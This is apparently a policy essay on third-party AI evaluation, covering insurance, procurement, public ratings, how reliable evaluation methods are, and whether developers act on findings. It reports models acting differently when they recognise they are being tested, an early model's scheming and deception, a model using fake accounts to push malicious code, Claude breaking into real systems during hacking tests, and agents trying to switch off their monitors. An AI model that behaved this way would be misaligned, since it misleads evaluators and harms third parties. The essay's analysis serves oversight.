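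To price a policy, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost. If an accident would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year when the yearly chance is one in 1,000, and $1 million when it is one in 100,000. A careful expert might consider both figures plausible, which makes the price too uncertain for any company to run a business on.

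Past experience is little help in estimating the risk of such an accident. Suppose six developers have each operated for five years without one. Those 30 company-years are consistent, at 95% confidence, with an annual risk of nearly 10% per company. Showing that the annual risk was below one in 1,000 would take thousands of company-years without an accident, and the technology would have changed many times by then.

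The losses may also come all at once. Imagine an insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will get about ten a year and rarely more than 20. If all the customers use the same model and a single flaw would affect them all, the long-run average is still ten a year, but the insurer will probably get no claims for centuries and then 10,000 together. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company but not thousands of losses from the same mistake.

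An evaluation that gave good evidence that the chance of a disaster was below one in 10,000 would reduce the top of the insurer's range from $100 million to $10 million. But evaluators can't yet turn a model's test scores into a probability of disaster, so insurers instead limit what they will pay. With a limit of $50 million, a disaster that does $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $50 million. The insurer will care whether accidents happen, but it has no financial reason to find out what would make one catastrophic.

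A law could require AI developers to hold a minimum amount of insurance and to share the cost of a large accident, as the owners of American nuclear plants must. Each developer would then have a reason to care how well its rivals were assessed. Without such a law, insurance creates plenty of work for evaluators who test customer-service agents but little for those who test whether models could help someone make biological weapons.

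### Governments and businesses as customers

A government can create demand for assessments by refusing to buy products that lack them. The United States does this with cloud computing through FedRAMP, a programme that began in 2011. Under FedRAMP, a company that wants to store federal data has usually needed a security assessment by an accredited outside firm. Companies paid for the assessments because they wanted the contracts, and dozens of firms started offering assessments.

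California has tried a softer approach with AI. Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) on March 30. *Newsom Signs Order Requiring AI Companies to Prevent Misuse* (Fredly, 2026) reports that state agencies had 120 days to recommend new certifications in which companies would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against misuse, such as the distribution of child sexual abuse material. Companies could therefore vouch for their own safeguards without an outsider checking whether they work.

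The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, complains that the order imposes "stringent standards" without the analytical foundation Newsom had demanded when he vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024. "Stringent" seems too strong for a form that sellers fill in themselves, but the complaint about evidence is reasonable. California could answer it better by asking for independent test results. It could do this without a new mandate on the whole industry, by starting with the systems that make important decisions about people's benefits or health care.

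Many businesses already refuse to sign a contract with a software supplier until it produces a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's security controls. The supplier chooses and pays the accountant. Some customers read the report closely, but at others the purchasing department only confirms that it exists. Customers could easily end up treating AI certificates as the same kind of formality, particularly certificates for management systems.

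Customers are more demanding when they would suffer from a mistake. A hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' records has good reason to want the error rate measured correctly and on its own records. It has much less reason to pay for a study of whether the underlying model could help a terrorist, because if that happened, the hospital would be no worse off than one that had bought a different model. Business demand will therefore probably grow with the use of AI, but most of it will be for tests of reliability, privacy and bias.

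### Cars bought at a dealer

Public ratings don't depend on persuading companies to buy their own assessments. The US government has published crash-test results for cars since the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, started its own ratings in the 1990s, and so did Euro NCAP, a European programme backed by governments and motoring clubs. The testers commonly buy cars from dealers. The manufacturer can't refuse the test, choose a specially strengthened car or stop publication.

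When Euro NCAP released its first results in February 1997, the Rover 100 got one star out of four. Its sales collapsed, and Rover soon stopped making it. A Volvo earned four stars five months after those first results, although manufacturers had protested that the test was too severe for any car to do so.

The ratings seem to reflect how well cars protect people in real crashes. The insurance institute found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Its insurers pay for injuries and damaged cars, so they want ratings that predict both, and they have millions of claims to check the ratings against.

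Carmakers have also learned to build for the test. In 2012 the institute added a crash test in which only the driver's-side front corner hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned a "good" rating for the driver's side, and only one did equally well. The institute then began rating the passenger's side too.

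AI already has some public ratings, including Gray Swan's tracker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies with the help of an independent review panel. It is more like a review of carmakers' safety policies than a crash test, because it grades companies' practices rather than their products.

Testing AI models independently is harder than testing cars. A carmaker can't take back a car that a tester has bought for a crash test, but an AI developer can close a tester's account. A car also stays the same after the test, while a developer can change a model or its filters overnight. And a tester who buys access to a chatbot can't remove its safeguards.

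Some of these difficulties are fairly easy to solve. A rater could use accounts that the developer can't identify, keep part of its test secret, change that part regularly and repeat the test after every major update. It would also need money from someone other than the developers. Car insurers fund crash tests because they pay claims when cars crash, but AI insurers are still too small to support a comparable institute, so donors or governments would have to start one.

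Fear of a bad rating could also lead companies to buy evaluations of their own. Carmakers run many crash tests before a new model reaches an official tester, because they want to find weaknesses before the public does. An AI developer that expected a public test of its agents might hire an assessor beforehand for the same reason. It would want a demanding one, because a flattering report could miss problems that the public test would reveal.

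### Who wants the assessment to be right?

| Source of demand | Strength in December 2026 | Does it reward an accurate assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Certain from 2028, but small | Only slightly; the company chooses the auditor and the fines are low |
| EU code | Moderate, and dependent on enforcement | Yes, if the AI Office examines the evaluations and rejects poor ones |
| Lawsuits | Strong for harm to children, weak for catastrophes | Yes, as long as a certificate isn't a complete defence |
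| Insurance | Small but growing for AI agents | Yes, up to the limit of the policy |
| California's procurement order | Very weak | No; it asks for the seller's own account |
| Business customers | Growing outside the frontier | Yes, for faults that would hurt the customer |
| Public ratings | Established for released products, with few funders | Yes, if the rater doesn't depend on developers |

Insurers, injured customers and careful business buyers all want the truth about risks that would cost them money. But the dangers of frontier models that worry people most would mainly harm members of the public who had bought nothing. These people can't commission an evaluation, and they couldn't collect compensation after a large enough disaster.

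A government has to act as the demanding buyer on their behalf. Requiring an audit, as Illinois does, only guarantees that a report will exist. AB 1 would go further by having the state assign evaluators, which removes much of a developer's power to reward a lenient one. The European Commission can already appoint experts to evaluate a model. Either government would still have to check some of the work, since an evaluator who can't lose the client may have little reason to try hard.

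## Whether the methods are reliable and the findings change decisions

Proposals to expand third-party evaluation assume that evaluators can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and that somebody will act when they find a dangerous one. If either assumption is wrong, a government that pays for evaluations will waste its money. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on both.

### One model, two scores

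When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it published two scores from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. In a simple set-up, the model fixed 63.7% of 489 faults. It fixed 70.3% of the same 489 faults when it tried each one several times and Anthropic's software discarded attempts that broke existing tests, then used a second model to choose among the rest.

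Both scores are valid. The first is closer to what a customer gets from a single request, and the second to what someone with more money for computing could get. An assessor worried about misuse should care more about the second, because a criminal can also try again. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the prompt format, the model's settings and the software around it as part of what a test measures. Two honest assessors can therefore publish different scores for the same model, and readers can't compare them without knowing how each test was set up.

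The number of attempts matters even more when an assessor tests safeguards. Suppose a model's safeguards fail at random on 1% of attempts. An assessor who tries ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker who writes a program to try 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

Agents make comparison even harder. Drawing on a workshop, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing evaluation practices suit agents badly, because agents act on their own over time and pursue open-ended goals. An agent may take hundreds of steps, so a missing tool or a badly worded instruction near the start can change every later step.

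### When a model recognises the test

In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit assessor, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they believe they are talking to. Its researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only who they told the model it was talking to. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* But the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer when they believed the person worked at an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," said Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

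Apollo Research (2026) describes the worst case, in which a model that can deceive people recognises tests, looks harmless in them and behaves differently once customers have it. Even if no current model does this, models that behave slightly better for evaluators would make test results slightly too good, by an unknown amount. In March, METR (2026) raised the possibility that awareness of being tested had weakened Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

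A disagreement in October shows how hard it can be to interpret evaluation results. In July, during a hacking test run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for approval. Anthropic and the institute each investigated and found that newer models did far less of this. As XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports, Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed. The institute couldn't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. If Anthropic is right, customers should see the improvement too, but they may not if the models were cautious only because they were being tested.

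Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that assessors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that random samples of ordinary use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. An assessor could reasonably test for dangers that haven't happened yet and also use records of ordinary use to check whether the model behaves as it does in tests.

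Access to a model's internals may also help assessors test models that can recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to this recognition. When they suppressed those signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The increase gives a rough idea of how much recognising the tests had made its results look better, but an assessor who can only send prompts can't run this experiment.

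### Tests that become too easy and reports that arrive late

METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* describes this as the limit of METR's method.

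The top of that range is more than six times the bottom. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above, say, 40 hours, it couldn't have determined from the test whether the promise applied. METR can add longer tasks, but to confirm that a task takes a person 40 hours, it has to pay a skilled person, preferably several, to work on it for a week. By the time the tasks are ready, newer models may be able to do most of them.

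Careful reviews can also be out of date by the time they are published. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of July 15. METR published its reviews of two sections on October 20 and November 5, roughly 14 and 16 weeks later, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought even the month between the coverage date and the company's own report was now a long time.

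GovAI wants embedded evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. That would help, and so would starting tests earlier in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The dates support this argument, though Apollo has an interest in it because it is becoming an embedded evaluator.

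### Agreeing that the risk is low

METR's October review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had less access than METR's embedded staff later received. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

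The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

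METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the safety of the July models but did not endorse the company's evidence for it. Its agreement rests largely on those models being weak, so it will stop applying as models improve. An endorsement of the evidence would have lasted longer, because it would have meant that Anthropic could detect a dangerous model when it built one.

Anthropic's evidence about hidden misalignment is hard to certify because the conclusion depends on combining several weaker arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It supports this with four arguments, drawn from experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how the company trained these models, and its assessment of their behaviour. Each argument alone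 supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a misaligned model has a one-in-five chance of getting past each of four checks. If the checks are independent, its chance of getting past all four is one in 625. But if it gets past them by recognising that it is being tested, and it always recognises either all four tests or none, the chance is still one in five. Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

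METR has several times accepted Anthropic's conclusion while criticising the case for it. In its review of the company's sabotage report in the spring, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR went further in its May review, writing that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It also found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

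| METR's review in 2026 | Conclusion METR accepted | What METR said about the case for it |
|---|---|---|
| March, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk very low | Several supporting claims were weak; METR relied partly on weeks of uneventful public use |
| May, on automated research | Risk very low | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate; METR relied on later evidence, including its own tests |
| October, on misalignment | Risk low | Far from adequate; METR relied mainly on the limits of the models' abilities |
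| November, on automated research | Risk low | The models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold |

"METR agrees risk is low" would be an accurate headline for all four. A pass-or-fail certificate would give the same summary officially, but it would leave out why the assessor agreed and when that reason will stop being good enough, which are the things a regulator most needs to know.

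### Turning access into evidence

Brookings stated in the title of its September article that access is not evidence, and asked how to make sure that companies' new promises of access produce useful results. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has "exactly the same effect" as giving the auditor none, because the auditor can't get anything done either way. He said that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an audit team needs someone who understands each job on the development team.

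Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* offers three questions to help assessors turn access into evidence: what exactly is the claim, what was tested, and does the test support the claim? In the guide's example, a model's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems shows that it can solve such problems, but not that it reasons about mathematics as broadly as a human expert.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch agents that try to switch off their own supervision. An embedded assessor with full access to the alerts finds 40 from the past month, all harmless. The assessor learns almost nothing about the claim from these, because an attempt that the monitors missed would not have produced an alert. To test the claim, the assessor has to stage attempts. If it stages 100 and the monitors catch 92, the catch rate for attempts of that kind is probably between 85% and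 96%. The assessor should also report how it designed the attempts, because a clever agent may find a method that the assessor didn't think of.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would organise all of an evaluator's work around safety claims, which developers would state and evaluators would try to verify or refute in public reports. Companies would therefore have to make claims precise enough to verify, and Cotra complained that they make few. Assessors should also state in advance what result would count against a claim, because a bad result is too easy to explain away afterwards.

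More access lets auditors run better tests, but even an audit at one of the higher AI Assurance Levels would be worth little if its tests measured the wrong thing.

### 154 findings without a public answer

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for signs that companies act on evaluators' findings. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

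The researchers classed a minority of these, 211, as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding.

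The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments did little better, with some effect on policy found for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

These figures show how little companies can prove about their responses, and probably understate how often they respond. A developer may fix a problem quietly to avoid embarrassment or telling attackers where to look. It may already have been working on the problem, or may have replaced the model before the report came out. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether this happened. The count could also make companies look better than they are, since a company can announce a fix that doesn't work.

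The study therefore shows that a customer, an insurer or a legislator usually can't find out whether a company has dealt with a known danger, but not that companies ignore most outside findings. The researchers recommend formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in other industries. In aviation, for example, the Transportation Department must reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board. AI developers could do the same for serious findings, replying confidentially to the assessor where a public reply would help attackers. Assessors could then retest and report whether the fix had worked.

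### Outside findings that made a difference

In some documented cases, outside findings have affected what a company released. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version after further training. It said its own tests had shown much the same behaviour, so it's hard to say how much difference Apollo's finding made.

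GPT-6.2 Astra is a clearer case, because OpenAI supplied an updated variant after SecureBio reported the problem with DNA screening. SecureBio found the problem while OpenAI could still address it easily. Examples of an outside finding that made a company postpone a launch are much harder to find.

Preparing for an outside review can also lead a company to find problems before the assessor does. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. While gathering transcripts for METR to review in August, the company noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

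The British institute published its report on Mythos 5 within days of Anthropic's first disclosure. By the end of August, Anthropic had published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes changes it had made over the previous month. Because the two sets of embarrassing incidents came so close together, the changes can't be credited to the institute alone.

In each of these cases the company chose to act. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* reports co-founder Gabriel Alfour's argument that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them, and that no meaningful regulation would yet halt a model because of a test result. The second claim is a little too strong now that the European Commission can restrict a model's sale, but it remains true in the United States. GovAI recommends clear escalation mechanisms, which would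 at least stop a serious finding from getting stuck with a middle manager who wants to protect a launch.

### Should the industry wait for better methods?

If methods are this unreliable, expanding the industry now could make it routine to issue certificates based on weak tests. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, 2026) bases a similar warning on the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that people who have to meet a target end up working for the measure instead of the purpose behind it. AI makes this worse because the model taking the test may also detect the test's purpose.

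Growth could also favour the wrong methods. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that commonly used static benchmarks, which put the same questions to every model, may not measure what people think they measure. Investigations designed for a single case rarely work on a large scale. A firm that wants to sell hundreds of assessments a year will be tempted to use static benchmarks because they are cheap and junior staff can run them. Once laws and contracts refer to the resulting certificates, the firms that sell them and the companies that hold them will resist harder tests.

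The argument for using imperfect methods is that using them helps assessors improve them. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* describes both trusting evaluations and ignoring them as obvious ways to fail. METR learned that its tasks were too short by giving them to a stronger model. The British institute learned from running its hacking tests that it shouldn't allow open internet access during them, and has since cut it off. Assessors also need income to keep the people who learn these lessons, and a developer that has never had to give evaluators access won't have worked out how to do it safely.

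But paid, repeated use isn't enough to make a method reliable. Gujarat's pollution auditors had years of practice, and many of their reports were still worthless. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP repeatedly without learning to look for the wrong silicone. Practice improves a method when the people using it find out that they were wrong. AI assessors will seldom find that out from real catastrophes, so they need second teams to repeat their work, and they need to test their methods on models with planted flaws, like the one in Anthropic's blind auditing experiment.

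Immature methods are therefore a good reason to delay certificates, but not evaluations. Governments and donors can pay for many more evaluations now if each report gives the claim, the set-up, the number of attempts, the version tested and an expiry date. Assessors could introduce certificates one claim at a time, as they show in blind tests how often they catch a known fault. They may soon be able to certify that a product's safeguards stop a published list of attacks, but they are far from being able to certify that a model has no hidden goals. The case for waiting until all the methods mature is weaker because developers are releasing models in the meantime.
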